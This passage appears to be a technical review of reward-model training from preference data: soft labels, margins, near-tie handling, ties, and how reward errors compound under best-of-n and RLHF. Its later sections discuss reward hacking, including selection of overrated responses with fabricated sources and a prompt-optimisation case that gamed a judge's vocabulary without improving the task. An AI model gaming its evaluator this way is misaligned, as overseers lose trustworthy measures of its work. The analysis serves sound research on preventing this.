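All three benchmarks use a language model to judge responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that the weighted version performs best, but the standard errors on AlpacaEval are about 1.7 points and the 95% intervals on Arena Hard are roughly ±3 points. The advantage on RewardBench therefore did not lead to a clearly better policy. Wang and colleagues describe the weighted loss as the optimal formulation in the slides accompanying the paper. That is a fair summary of their reward model results, but not of the policy results.

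### Soft labels

Kim and colleagues object that the standard loss treats every preference as certain, a target that only an infinite score difference could satisfy. Their method instead sets

t = σ(γm),

where m is the difference between the two responses' quality ratings and γ is a constant. The target is close to one half for near-ties and close to 1 for clear pairs.

The targets depend heavily on γ. With a rating difference of 1, the target is 62% at γ = 0.5 and 99% at γ = 4.4, the lowest and highest values the paper illustrates. Kim and colleagues chose γ by validation accuracy, which depends on rankings, so the procedure doesn't tie the targets to how often people would choose each response. They report that their models are better calibrated than those trained with binary labels. Finite targets should reduce overconfidence from memorised labels, but the theoretical guarantee holds only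 if the targets are correct.

They tested soft labels in DPO on two datasets. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rates each response from 1 to 10. In SHP, the rating of each Reddit reply is its net votes. The next table gives MT-Bench scores, which run from 1 to 10.

| Model and training data | Before DPO | Binary labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
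| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The improvement is much larger on SHP, where training the 7B model on binary labels made it worse. Kim and colleagues suggest human preferences are noisier, which makes it more important to distinguish strong preferences from weak ones. Reddit votes also reflect things other than preference, such as how long a reply has had to collect them, so this may not generalise to paid annotators.

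Kim and colleagues also used the UltraFeedback models as reward models, ranking responses by their DPO scores. Soft labels raised the RewardBench average from 59.4 to 62.3 for the 2B model and from 73.0 to 75.6 for the 7B model. The 7B model improved by 9.4 points on test pairs from older preference datasets and by 6.0 on reasoning, but its safety score fell by 2.6.

These experiments compare soft labels with binary labels, but not with margins or weights. They also derive m from separate ratings of the two responses. Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that preferences derived from such ratings worked comparatively poorly for training Bradley-Terry models, because two responses with the same rating often differ in quality.

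### Ranking pairs by strength

All three losses require a number for each pair, but annotators' ratings have an order and no natural unit. *ResponseRank*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, uses only the order. It groups pairs with comparable strength ratings, such as pairs judged by the same annotator, and ranks each group from the strongest preference to the weakest. The reward model is then trained to produce score differences that follow this ranking. Zero is placed last in the ranking, so the model is also trained to score the preferred response in every pair above the other.

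In a group of two pairs, where Δ₁ belongs to the stronger preference, the loss is

−log[e^(Δ₁)/(e^(Δ₁) + e^(Δ₂) + 1)] − log[e^(Δ₂)/(e^(Δ₂) + 1)].

The first term decreases as Δ₁, the difference for the stronger pair, rises above both Δ₂ and zero. The second term is the standard loss for the weaker pair. When both differences are zero, the gradient has size 2/3 for the stronger pair and 1/6 for the weaker pair, compared with 1/2 for each under the standard loss. When both differences are 1, training increases Δ₁ and decreases Δ₂. A group with a single pair gives the standard loss, so a developer can include data without strength ratings.

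The researchers tested several measures of strength on MultiPref. They trained each version 30 times on different splits of the data and evaluated it on RewardBench 2. Ranking pairs by agreement among the four annotators improved on the standard loss by 3.0 points and matched its final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by stated strength ("slight" or "clear") gained only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Ranking by response time, on the theory that people decide faster when a preference is strong, performed poorly. The annotators also had to fill in other fields, which probably obscured any relationship between time and strength.

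In a control experiment with random strength rankings, the method still did better on MultiPref's own test set than the standard loss trained for the same three passes through the data. The random rankings contained no information about preferences, so the benefit must have come from the form of the loss, which apparently reduces overfitting. Random rankings gave no such benefit on RewardBench 2. Comparisons of margins, weights and soft labels rarely include this control, so some of their gains may have the same cause.

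Ratings of stated strength may still be useful despite their weak result here. They had only two levels and most were the same, so few pairs could be ranked against each other. Agreement also combines four people's judgements, so it contains more information than one person's rating. A soft label equal to the vote share would use that information too and preserve calibration, but the experiment doesn't include one. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for using annotator agreement than for using it in this particular way.

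The researchers also trained reward models for simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, and used true returns to measure strength of preference. The resulting policies generally improved, but each setting had only five runs and the differences often fell within the confidence intervals.

### Strength estimated by the model

Collecting ratings costs money, so some methods estimate the margin from the model being trained. Qin and colleagues propose using the average Δ in each training batch as the margin for every pair below that average. If the average is 4, a pair with a Δ of 3 gets a push of 0.73 (treating the average as fixed) instead of 0.05. The batch average contains no information about which pairs people feel strongly about, so the pairs pushed hardest may well be near-ties. The required difference also rises as training spreads the scores.

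In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduce an act-adaptive margin for role-playing chatbots. (This method is unrelated to the CHARM that adjusts scores using Chatbot Arena ratings.) The margin is the log-probability that the model assigns to the preferred response minus the log-probability it assigns to the other. If the model finds the preferred response less probable, the margin is negative and training pushes the two scores apart less strongly. When the scores are equal (Δ = 0), a margin of −2 reduces this push from 0.5 to 0.12. This limits the damage from a wrong label, but it also makes the model's own mistakes harder to correct. Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement over the Bradley-Terry model, but the complete method also adds unlabelled data and a second training objective, so the margin's share of that improvement is unclear.

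*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* offers a controlled comparison, although it adds labels for the quality level of each response ("good", "normal" or "bad"), not for the strength of preference. Across four model sizes, the labels changed the average over four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, so extra information about quality evidently doesn't guarantee a large gain. The RewardBench score fell at every size, while the average of the other three benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points.

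### Clear pairs or near-ties?

Only Meta reports the effect of strength ratings separately for each annotator margin. The large margins raised accuracy by 1.6 points in the "significantly better" band and by 0.6 to 0.7 in the middle two, but lowered it by 0.2 in the lowest band. The small margins raised accuracy by 1.3 points in the top band and by 0.4 to 0.6 in the other three. Pairs in the lowest band had a margin of zero in both versions, so any improvement there must have come from what the model learned on other pairs. But a change of half a point is too small to rely on without knowing the number of pairs.

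RewardBench provides a rougher indication, because its Chat category compares good responses with bad ones and its Chat-Hard category compares great responses with merely good ones. In Wang and colleagues' results, loss weights raised the Chat-Hard score by 3.2 points when training began from the language model and by 2.8 when it began from the ratings model. The Chat score, which was already above 97 and had little room to improve, changed by +0.3 and −0.9, respectively. Additive margins changed the Chat-Hard score by −1.8 and +0.9. Giving clear pairs more weight can apparently improve accuracy on harder ones, perhaps because the labels on clear pairs are less noisy. However, Chat-Hard also includes deliberately misleading responses, so not all of its pairs are near-ties.

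In their speech experiments, Cao and colleagues did the opposite and improved accuracy on close pairs by giving them relatively more weight. The labels came from average listener ratings, which should be more reliable than one annotator's choice, and extra weight on close pairs is more likely to help when their labels are reliable.

A reward model can't reliably work out for itself which of those labels to trust. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate a reliability w for each pair and use the loss

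−log[wσ(Δ) + (1 − w)(1 − σ(Δ))].

A w of 0 reverses the label, whereas an ordinary loss weight of 0 would discard the pair. A w of one half makes the pair uninformative. Training lowers w when the model strongly contradicts the label. The method's win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, and it was higher than that of ordinary DPO trained on the unflipped labels.

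The same paper proves a limit on any such correction. If the true Δ is known, each label is equally likely to be intact or flipped, and each pair has one annotation, then the best possible test for a flipped label is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|Δ|). This is about 5% when Δ is 3 and 38% when Δ is 0.5. On near-ties, even a perfect reward model could detect flipped labels only slightly better than chance, so identifying them takes more judgements per pair.

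## Whether near-tied pairs teach or mislead

Flipped labels are hardest to detect on near-tied pairs, so a developer who can't collect more judgements has to decide whether to train on those pairs. Statistical theory supports keeping them, but only if their labels are reliable enough. Developers can also let annotators record a tie instead of making them choose between two responses that seem equally good.

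### Why close comparisons can be informative

Suppose that the Bradley-Terry model holds and a researcher wants to estimate Δ, here the difference in underlying quality, for a single pair. A vote reveals more about Δ if the chance of each outcome changes quickly as Δ changes. Fisher information measures this:

I = (dP/dΔ)² / (P(1 − P)),

where P is the probability that an annotator picks the first response. With n independent votes, the best estimate of Δ has a standard error of about 1/√(nI). Under Bradley-Terry, P = σ(Δ) and its slope is P(1 − P), so the formula reduces to I = P(1 − P). This is 0.25 at a tie, 0.105 at Δ = 2 and 0.045 at Δ = 3. A standard error of 0.1 therefore takes 400 votes at a tie and about 2,200 at Δ = 3. On a clear pair nearly all the votes are the same, which makes it hard to tell a gap of 3 from a gap of 5.

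*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* similarly concludes that annotators should compare responses that are relatively close in reward, based on a bound on a reward model's errors. The bound converts an error in predicted probability into an error in Δ by dividing by p(1 − p), so an error of one percentage point becomes 0.04 at a tie and 0.22 at Δ = 3.

Near-ties also keep influencing the reward model late in training, because the standard loss gives larger gradients to pairs whose scores are still close. If a dataset is split equally between near-ties with equal scores and clear pairs in which the preferred response leads by 3, the near-ties supply 91% of the total gradient on the scores. This helps if their labels reflect real differences in quality. If the labels are arbitrary, the reward model can reduce its loss on them only by memorising them.

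Estimating a gap precisely is also different from finding out which response is better. It takes about 10 votes to put the estimate two standard errors from zero when the gap is 2, and about 1,600 when the gap is 0.1.

### When flipped labels reverse the order

These figures assume that annotators make only the errors that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Suppose that carelessness also flips each label with probability ε. Then

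P = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ),

and the information becomes

I = (1 − 2ε)² · [σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))]² / (P(1 − P)).

At a tie, P is one half for any ε, so I = (1 − 2ε)²/4. If annotators guess on 60% of pairs, the flip rate ε is 30%, and I falls from 0.25 to 0.04.

| Δ | Flip rate | Information per vote | Votes for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.250 | 400 |
| 2 | 0% | 0.105 | 950 |
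| 3 | 0% | 0.045 | 2,200 |
| 0 | 30% | 0.040 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.087 | 1,150 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.008 | 12,900 |

When 30% of labels are flipped at a tie and 2% at Δ = 2, the clear pair is about twice as informative as the tie. Noise makes the clear pair more informative only if it is concentrated on near-ties. If the flip rate is 30% everywhere, the tie is still five times as informative. If the clear pair's flip rate stays at 2%, the tie becomes less informative once its flip rate passes about 20%.

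It is difficult to tell whether real flip rates are that high. GPT-4 agreed with HH-RLHF labels at a rate close to chance on pairs where the average Δ across ten reward models was near zero. Frequent flips could explain this, but so could near-ties in quality, since the Bradley-Terry model predicts roughly 50% agreement at a tie even if nobody is careless.

Random flips average out with enough data, but a consistent bias does not. If annotators treat the longer response as if its quality were 0.5 higher, the longer of two equally good responses wins 62% of the time. A shorter response that is better by 3 still wins 92% of the time, compared with 95% without the bias. Length therefore decides the label most often on near-ties. Discarding near-ties removes the bias if annotators consider length only when they can't tell which response is better. If they give length the same small bonus on every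 pair, a reward model can learn the bias from clear pairs too.

Verbosity and format were among the most common causes of annotator disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, so the worry is reasonable. But the evidence is indirect, because responses that divide annotators are not necessarily close in quality.

### Similar responses and offsetting differences

A reward model learns how much different features of a response matter, rather than estimating Δ separately for every pair. This changes which pairs are most useful.

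Take the simplest case, in which quality depends on one feature with weight w and two responses differ in that feature by d. Then Δ = wd, and one vote carries information about w equal to

d² · σ(wd)(1 − σ(wd)).

With w = 1, this is 0.0025 at a gap of 0.1, 0.42 at a gap of 2 and 0.41 at a gap of 3. It peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where 92% of people prefer the better response. The near-tied pair teaches very little because its responses hardly differ in the only feature that matters.

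Near-tied pairs are informative when large differences cancel out. If one proof is much more rigorous and the other is much easier to follow, annotators may split evenly, and their votes then reveal a lot about how they trade rigour against clarity. Two proofs that are equally rigorous and equally clear may have the same quality gap, but votes on them reveal nothing about this tradeoff.

The same paper that recommends close comparisons also reports an experiment suggesting that many near-ties are of the less useful kind. The researchers had a gold model score ten responses to each prompt. They trained some reward models on pairs of the two middle-ranked responses and others on pairs of the best and worst, then used each reward model for best-of-n selection. Training on the middle-ranked pairs often failed to raise the gold score, while training on the best-and-worst pairs worked well. The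 labels followed the Bradley-Terry probabilities with no extra flips, so careless labeling can't explain the difference. The result also didn't depend on which pairs a test set included, because the test measured the gold scores of the selected responses.

Ordinary preference data may have the same weakness as a training set of only middle-ranked pairs, because randomly chosen pairs in the study had average score differences about as small.

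### Flipping and smoothing weak pairs

Wang and colleagues also used the ten reward models they had trained on HH-RLHF to sort its training data. The average Δ was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, so on average the models scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on those labels. The researchers ranked the pairs by average Δ, split them into ten equal groups of about 15,000, and trained a new reward model on each group.

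Reward models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than guessing on the held-out pairs. Those trained on the next two groups, where the average Δ was around zero, were about 50% accurate. The other groups produced much better models, although the highest group did not produce the best one. That group's model had a training loss that fell quickly while its validation loss rose, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model learning superficial patterns.

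These held-out pairs were unfiltered, so the test did not favour clear pairs by design. But the groups depend on what the ten models had already learned. If most annotators like detailed answers and a minority like brief ones, the minority's labels will tend to have a negative Δ. A reward model trained only on those labels will do badly on held-out pairs labelled mostly by the majority, even if every label is sincere. The result for the near-zero groups is easier to interpret. It suggests that a reward model trained on 15,000 such pairs learns almost nothing that carries over to other pairs.

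Flipping the labels in the two lowest groups improved the reward models trained on them. Label smoothing, a form of soft labeling, also reduced the damage from the lowest group but had almost no effect on a near-zero group.

The researchers then trained on the whole dataset and compared the methods on three sets of held-out labels. Ordinary training and training with an additive margin did best on the original labels. Versions that also flipped or smoothed the suspicious labels were more stable on GPT-4's labels and on the subset where those labels matched the original ones. That subset excludes many of the near-ties and mislabelled pairs that the methods treat differently. The case for flipping and smoothing therefore depends on trusting GPT-4's labels over the annotators'.

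The policies provide some further evidence. When the researchers ran PPO without a KL penalty, KL divergence rose steadily with reward models trained on flipped or smoothed labels, but rose rapidly and erratically late in training with the others. GPT-4 preferred the policies from all four modified methods to the ordinary one on harmful prompts, with smaller gains on helpful prompts. But one of the four methods only added a margin and changed no labels, so correcting labels can't fully explain the gains.

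A follow-up by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, turns the average Δ into a soft label of σ(Δ). In one HH-RLHF pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice. The average Δ was −5.86, so the target is 0.003 and training in effect reverses the label. A near-tie with an average Δ of zero gets a target of 0.5, which pulls the two scores together.

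A target of 0.5 is sensible if the two responses really are equally good. But the target is also 0.5 when the responses are two proofs that differ by one wrong sign and all ten models miss the error. Training on that target discourages the new reward model from learning to detect the error, even if the annotator labelled the pair correctly.

### Keeping only clear pairs

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) test the removal of near-ties more directly. They train an initial reward model on all the data, calculate the size of Δ for each pair, and train a second model on only the pairs with the largest values. Because they ignore the sign of Δ, a pair stays in the data even if the initial model strongly contradicts its label.

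Their theoretical argument is weak. They compare the loss from a single label with the loss from the full preference probability p and conclude that the mismatch is smaller for strong preferences. But their formula averages p and Δ separately, as if they were independent, although p = σ(Δ). For a single pair, the squared mismatch is (1 − p)²Δ², which is zero at an exact tie because either label then gives the same loss of 0.69. The mismatch is largest when Δ is about 1.3. The formula gives no reason to discard exact ties, so only the experiments support the filter.

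Lin and colleagues tested reward models on an unfiltered random sample of 1,000 held-out HH-RLHF pairs. Models trained on filtered data were about as accurate as those trained on a random sample of the same size, but their "calibrated accuracy" was higher. This measure is calculated from σ(Δ), where Δ is the labelled winner's score minus the loser's.

Despite its name, this measure can improve as calibration gets worse. Suppose a reward model ranks 70 of 100 pairs correctly and the two scores in every pair differ by 1. Its average σ(Δ) is 59%. Doubling all its scores raises this average to 65%, but it also raises the model's predicted accuracy from 73% to 88%, while its actual accuracy stays at 70%.

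The results for policies are more impressive. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with the preferred responses in the test set, and the table gives the win rates, with the share of data used in brackets.

| Policy | Before RLHF | All pairs | Best random sample | Best filtered sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 44.1% | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1% | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
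| Mistral 7B | 47.1% | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

Lin and colleagues used these same test results to choose how much data to keep, which exaggerates filtering's advantage over training on all pairs. But they chose the size of the random samples the same way, and filtering still beat random sampling by 6 to 9 points. It also did better at nearly every sample size. Filtering worked best when it kept roughly half of the data, and Lin and colleagues suggest that stricter filtering teaches an oversimplified preference.

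Some of the gain may come from the scale of the scores. The higher average σ(Δ) at similar accuracy suggests that filtering widened the score differences, which acts like a weaker KL penalty in reinforcement learning. Unless the researchers retuned the penalty for each reward model, the policies trained with the filtered versions may be better partly because they were optimised harder.

Reward models trained on the pairs with the smallest differences had accuracy below 50%, so those pairs seem to have been misleading, not just uninformative. The initial model had trained on the same labels, which may be why some mislabelled pairs had small differences. In a sample of 512 training pairs, GPT-4 agreed with fewer than half of the original labels in the fifth with the smallest differences and with 83% in the fifth with the largest.

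For Llama 3, Meta filtered by annotator margin instead. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), Meta merged "significantly better" and "better" into one label and discarded pairs with either of the two weaker ratings. This rule would keep the two proofs if the annotator noticed the wrong sign, whereas a filter based on Δ would discard them if the reward model missed it. But the rule discards more of each new batch if near-ties become more common as the policy improves, as they did with Llama 2. Meta's choice suggests that a large developer could manage without the weaker pairs, but it doesn't show what those pairs would have added.

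### Recording ties

Discarding near-ties also discards the information that two responses are about equally good. Liu and colleagues, who argued that a Δ near zero often indicates a tie, propose a version of the Bradley-Terry model from 1967 that allows for ties:

P(first preferred) = σ(Δ − log θ), P(second preferred) = σ(−Δ − log θ),

with the remaining probability going to a tie. The constant θ controls how common ties are. At θ = 1 there are none, and the model is ordinary Bradley-Terry. At θ = 5, two equally good responses tie two thirds of the time.

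If annotators follow this model but must pick a winner, and pick at random when they see a tie, the standard loss underestimates the strength of their preferences. At θ = 5, a true Δ of 0.5 becomes 0.28, a Δ of 2 becomes 1.30 and a Δ of 5 becomes 4.06. The reduction is proportionally largest for near-ties, but it never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), or 0.96 here, and never reverses a preference.

Whether this is a distortion depends on what the scores should predict. A Δ of 1.30 correctly predicts that 79% of annotators will choose the first response when forced to choose. A more serious problem is that the shrunken differences don't sum correctly. If A is better than B by 2 and B is better than C by 2, forced choices imply a difference of 1.30 for each of those pairs and 3.08 between A and C. No set of single scores can produce all three, because the first two differences sum to 2.60.

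The experiments on this model are small. Correcting for forced choices with θ = 5 raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 53.3% to 60.4% for a 160-million-parameter language model trained by DPO. With 2.8 billion parameters, the corrected policy won 54% to 56% of decided comparisons against ordinary DPO, according to two language model judges. To test training on recorded ties, the researchers used two language models to label them. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, one labeled 847 as ties and the other labeled 3,553, or about 2%. People declare draws far more often in Chatbot Arena, so these labels are a poor substitute for human ones.

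*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* proposes a simpler method that turns a tie into a soft label of 0.5 and "slightly better" into a value such as 0.75. This preserves calibration if the labels for a pair average to the true share of people who prefer the first response. To encourage this, the paper suggests telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response.

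Letting annotators mark ties makes the labels less noisy. If 80% of people prefer the first response, a 0/1 label has a variance of 0.16. If annotators instead give a 1 with probability 0.6 and a 0.5 with probability 0.4, the average is still 0.8 but the variance is only 0.06. At an exact tie, a label of 0.5 has no variance, while a forced choice has a variance of 0.25.

The researchers tested this with simulated labels from a 27-billion-parameter reward model. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, changing from two levels to three raised accuracy on RewardBench from 76.7% to 80.2%, and five levels raised it to 81.0%. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset hardly changed. The simulated labels had the correct average by design, but real annotators' labels might not.

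A second experiment kept the total at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties.

| Share of ties | Llama 1B, held-out pairs | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, held-out pairs | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

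A reward model trained only on ties learns nothing about which response is better, because it can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same score. Mixed with other pairs, ties slightly improved accuracy on the held-out pairs and had no consistent effect on RewardBench. At 75% ties, only 8,192 pairs had a winner, yet accuracy held up. The ties may have made up for having fewer pairs with a winner, or 8,192 may have been enough. The paper doesn't report training on those 8,192 pairs alone, which would have shown which explanation is right.

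Ties had a much clearer effect on confidence. A tie share of 25% reduced the loss, measured against the larger model's probabilities, from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69, so both reward models were badly overconfident without ties.

Neither method's scores distinguish equal quality from divided taste. Δ is zero in both cases, even if annotators call a tie only when the quality is equal.

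The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 uses questions with several valid answers to test whether a reward model scores equally good responses alike. Pairwise accuracy can't test this because every test pair has a winner. If a user asks for a prime number below ten, forcing annotators to choose between 2 and 7 can teach a reward model to prefer one arbitrarily, whereas a target preference probability of 0.5 pulls their scores together. The experiments with tie-aware and ordinal training predate RewardBench 2, so they don't show how much either method would improve results on the Ties subset.

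## What a ranking error costs once the reward model chooses

Touvron and colleagues write in the Llama 2 paper that accuracy on more distinct responses "matters the most" for improving the chat model. If they are right, developers can largely ignore a reward model's mistakes on near-ties. But the paper reports no experiment that isolates this effect. Its comparison of training margins measures reward model accuracy, not the quality of policies trained with those models. There is still a reasonable argument for the claim, and simple arithmetic shows how far it holds.

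### The gap times the chance of an error

Suppose a policy writes two responses and the reward model picks one. If it picks the worse one, the user loses the difference in quality between them. That loss might be 0.1 for two nearly identical summaries, but 3 if the model picks the painkiller overdose over the correct dose. The average loss at a given quality gap is therefore the gap multiplied by the chance of an error, so the same error rate can produce very different losses. Gans (2026) uses the same approach from decision theory in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, assigning separate losses to false positives and false negatives and multiplying each loss by the probability of that error.

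If the reward model errs as often as a single annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model, it picks the worse response with probability σ(−d) at a quality gap of d, so the average loss is d · σ(−d). The figures below are an original calculation, not a published result.

| Quality gap d | Chance of an error | Average loss per comparison | Loss avoided by one more point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
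| 0.1 | 48% | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.19 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.27 | 0.010 |
| 1.28 | 22% | 0.28 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.24 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.14 | 0.030 |

The loss peaks at a quality gap of about 1.28, where 78% of annotators would choose the better response. It is small for near-ties, since the two responses differ little in quality, and for the clearest pairs, where errors are rare.

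The last column is more favorable to Meta's claim. An extra percentage point of accuracy is worth six times as much at a gap of 3 as at a gap of 0.5. But accuracy can rise by only about five more points at a gap of 3, compared with 38 at a gap of 0.5.

The total loss also depends on how often each gap occurs. For example, if 1,000 comparisons include 500 at a gap of 0.5, 300 at 1, 150 at 2 and 50 at 3, the reward model makes about 290 errors. The smallest gap accounts for 65% of the errors but 43% of the total loss, and the largest gap accounts for 3% of the loss. Pairwise accuracy therefore exaggerates the importance of close pairs in this example, but they still account for more of the total loss than clear pairs because there are so many of them.

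Real reward models can be much worse on clear pairs than this calculation assumes. Meta's helpfulness model misranked 19.3% of the "significantly better" pairs, 32.5% of the "better" pairs and 45.3% of the "negligibly better / unsure" pairs. Errors on "significantly better" pairs lose more quality per comparison than errors on "negligibly better / unsure" pairs if the average quality gap is more than about 2.3 times as large, which is easy to believe. They lose more than errors on "better" pairs if the gap is more than about 1.7 times as large, which is less certain because the ratings have no unit. Some of the apparent errors on near-ties are also wrong labels, which strengthens Meta's case. Bradley-Terry units may also understate how much errors on clear pairs matter, as with the spelling mistake and the dangerous medical advice.

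So Meta's claim is plausible if the reward model chooses between pairs like those in the test set. Optimisation makes that assumption doubtful.

### One overrated response in a hundred

Best-of-n tends to select responses that the reward model overrates. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that an error can be rare under the original policy and common after selection. Whether a rare flaw appears among the n responses depends on n and on how often the policy produces that flaw.

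In an invented example, the quality of 99% of responses is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model ranks these responses perfectly. The other 1% have a quality of −3, perhaps because they cite convincing sources that don't exist, but the reward model scores them above all the rest. Best-of-n returns one of these bad responses whenever its n samples include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

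| n | Chance of selecting an overrated response | Average quality of the selected response | Average quality if none were overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.03 | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.06 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 47% | −0.19 | 2.34 |
| 256 | 92% | −2.56 | 2.83 |

The flaw hardly matters at n = 4, but at n = 64 the reward model selects an overrated response for almost half of all prompts, and its selections are worse on average than responses picked at random.

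This reward model would look excellent on a static test. It is 98% accurate on random pairs of responses. On pairs with a quality gap of at least 2, it is about 90% accurate, similar to the better figures Meta reported for "significantly better" pairs.

The example is deliberately harsh, because the overrated response outscores every good one. Bai and colleagues used a 52-billion-parameter reward model to choose from 1, 4, 16 or 64 responses, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the responses chosen from larger sets. Overrated responses must have been rarer in that experiment than in the example, or their scores less extreme.

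Wahi describes a real case of the same problem, in which the optimisation consisted of prompt edits and a language model judge did the scoring. One edit raised the share of explanations that passed the judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects, which was the actual task, did not change.

### Overrated and underrated responses

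Underrating a good response usually does less damage, because best-of-n can return another good one. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses this for a reward model that simply labels each response good or bad. Let p be the share of responses that are good, α the share of bad responses that the model labels good, and β the share of good responses that it labels bad. If at least one response gets a "good" label, the chance that the selected response really is good is

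p(1 − β)/(p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α).

Suppose half of all responses are good, and the reward model mislabels 10% of good responses and 10% of bad ones. If it selects a response it labeled good, that response is actually good 90% of the time. Halving the number of good responses labeled bad raises this to 90.5%, while halving the number of bad responses labeled good raises it to 94.7%, although both changes remove the same number of errors. Drawing more responses makes it more likely that at least one is labeled good, but doesn't make that label more likely to be correct.

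Overrating bad responses does more harm on hard prompts. If only 1% of responses are good, and the reward model approves all of them and 5% of the bad ones, only 17% of approved responses are good. Best-of-4 then returns an approved but bad response for 18% of such prompts, and best-of-64 for 82%. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) similarly argues that best-of-n becomes increasingly prone to false acceptances on hard prompts unless n is large enough.

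### When wrong answers have more variable scores

Most reward models give a range of scores, so the outcome depends on how high the best-scoring bad response scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies this for problems with checkable answers. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. Moving from one sample to two helps if the reward model's pairwise accuracy, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, is above 50%. At large n, only the highest scores among correct and incorrect answers matter.

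If both groups have normally distributed scores, best-of-n first improves and then gets worse when correct answers have the higher average but incorrect answers have the wider spread. The incorrect answers catch up at roughly

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and c and w stand for correct and wrong.

Yano and colleagues report these statistics for six recent reward models. On grade-school maths problems answered by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one 8B reward model gave correct answers an average score of 6.4 (variance 2.2) and incorrect answers an average of 2.5 (variance 7.5). If the scores were normally distributed, this model would rank a correct answer above an incorrect one 89% of the time, yet its selections would start to get worse at an n of around 125. The real turning point probably comes later, if there is one, because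 both sets of scores have a longer tail at the bottom than at the top. Some of the extra spread among incorrect answers therefore comes from answers with very low scores, which are never selected.

The researchers also simulated best-of-n on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. With the same reward model, overall accuracy rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192. On the subset where reward hacking occurred, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. Some of this drop was inevitable because of how they defined the subset, but the results show that overall accuracy can keep improving while selection becomes much worse on particular problems.

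In about 71% of the cases examined, correct answers had a higher average score, but incorrect answers had a wider spread of scores. Overall accuracy still rose up to n = 8,192, so this pattern evidently doesn't reliably predict whether selection will fail at a practical sample size.

### Reinforcement learning and the size of the error

In reinforcement learning the size of the overrating matters too, because the ideal policy reweights each response by e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose the original policy writes a bad response 1% of the time, and the reward model scores it 3 above all the others. The ideal policy writes it 17% of the time when β is 1 and 80% of the time when β is 0.5. If the reward model instead scored an equally rare good response 3 too low, the policy would almost never write it, but would lose at most a response it originally wrote 1% of the time.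 Gans describes RLHF as the same kind of exponential reweighting and argues that it can amplify errors in a misaligned reward.

Training can also make very rare responses common. If the original policy produces a bad response once in a million attempts, best-of-64 will sample it for about 0.006% of prompts. With the same score advantage of 3 and a β of 0.2, the ideal policy produces it 77% of the time. This is a worst case, because actual training must sample the response before it can reinforce it. But a test set of a few thousand pairs from the original policy would almost certainly not contain the response.

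### Catastrophic Goodhart

The KL penalty is meant to limit how far a policy shifts toward responses that the reward model overrates. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are extreme enough. The paper treats the score as true quality plus an error, and distinguishes heavy-tailed errors from light-tailed ones. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

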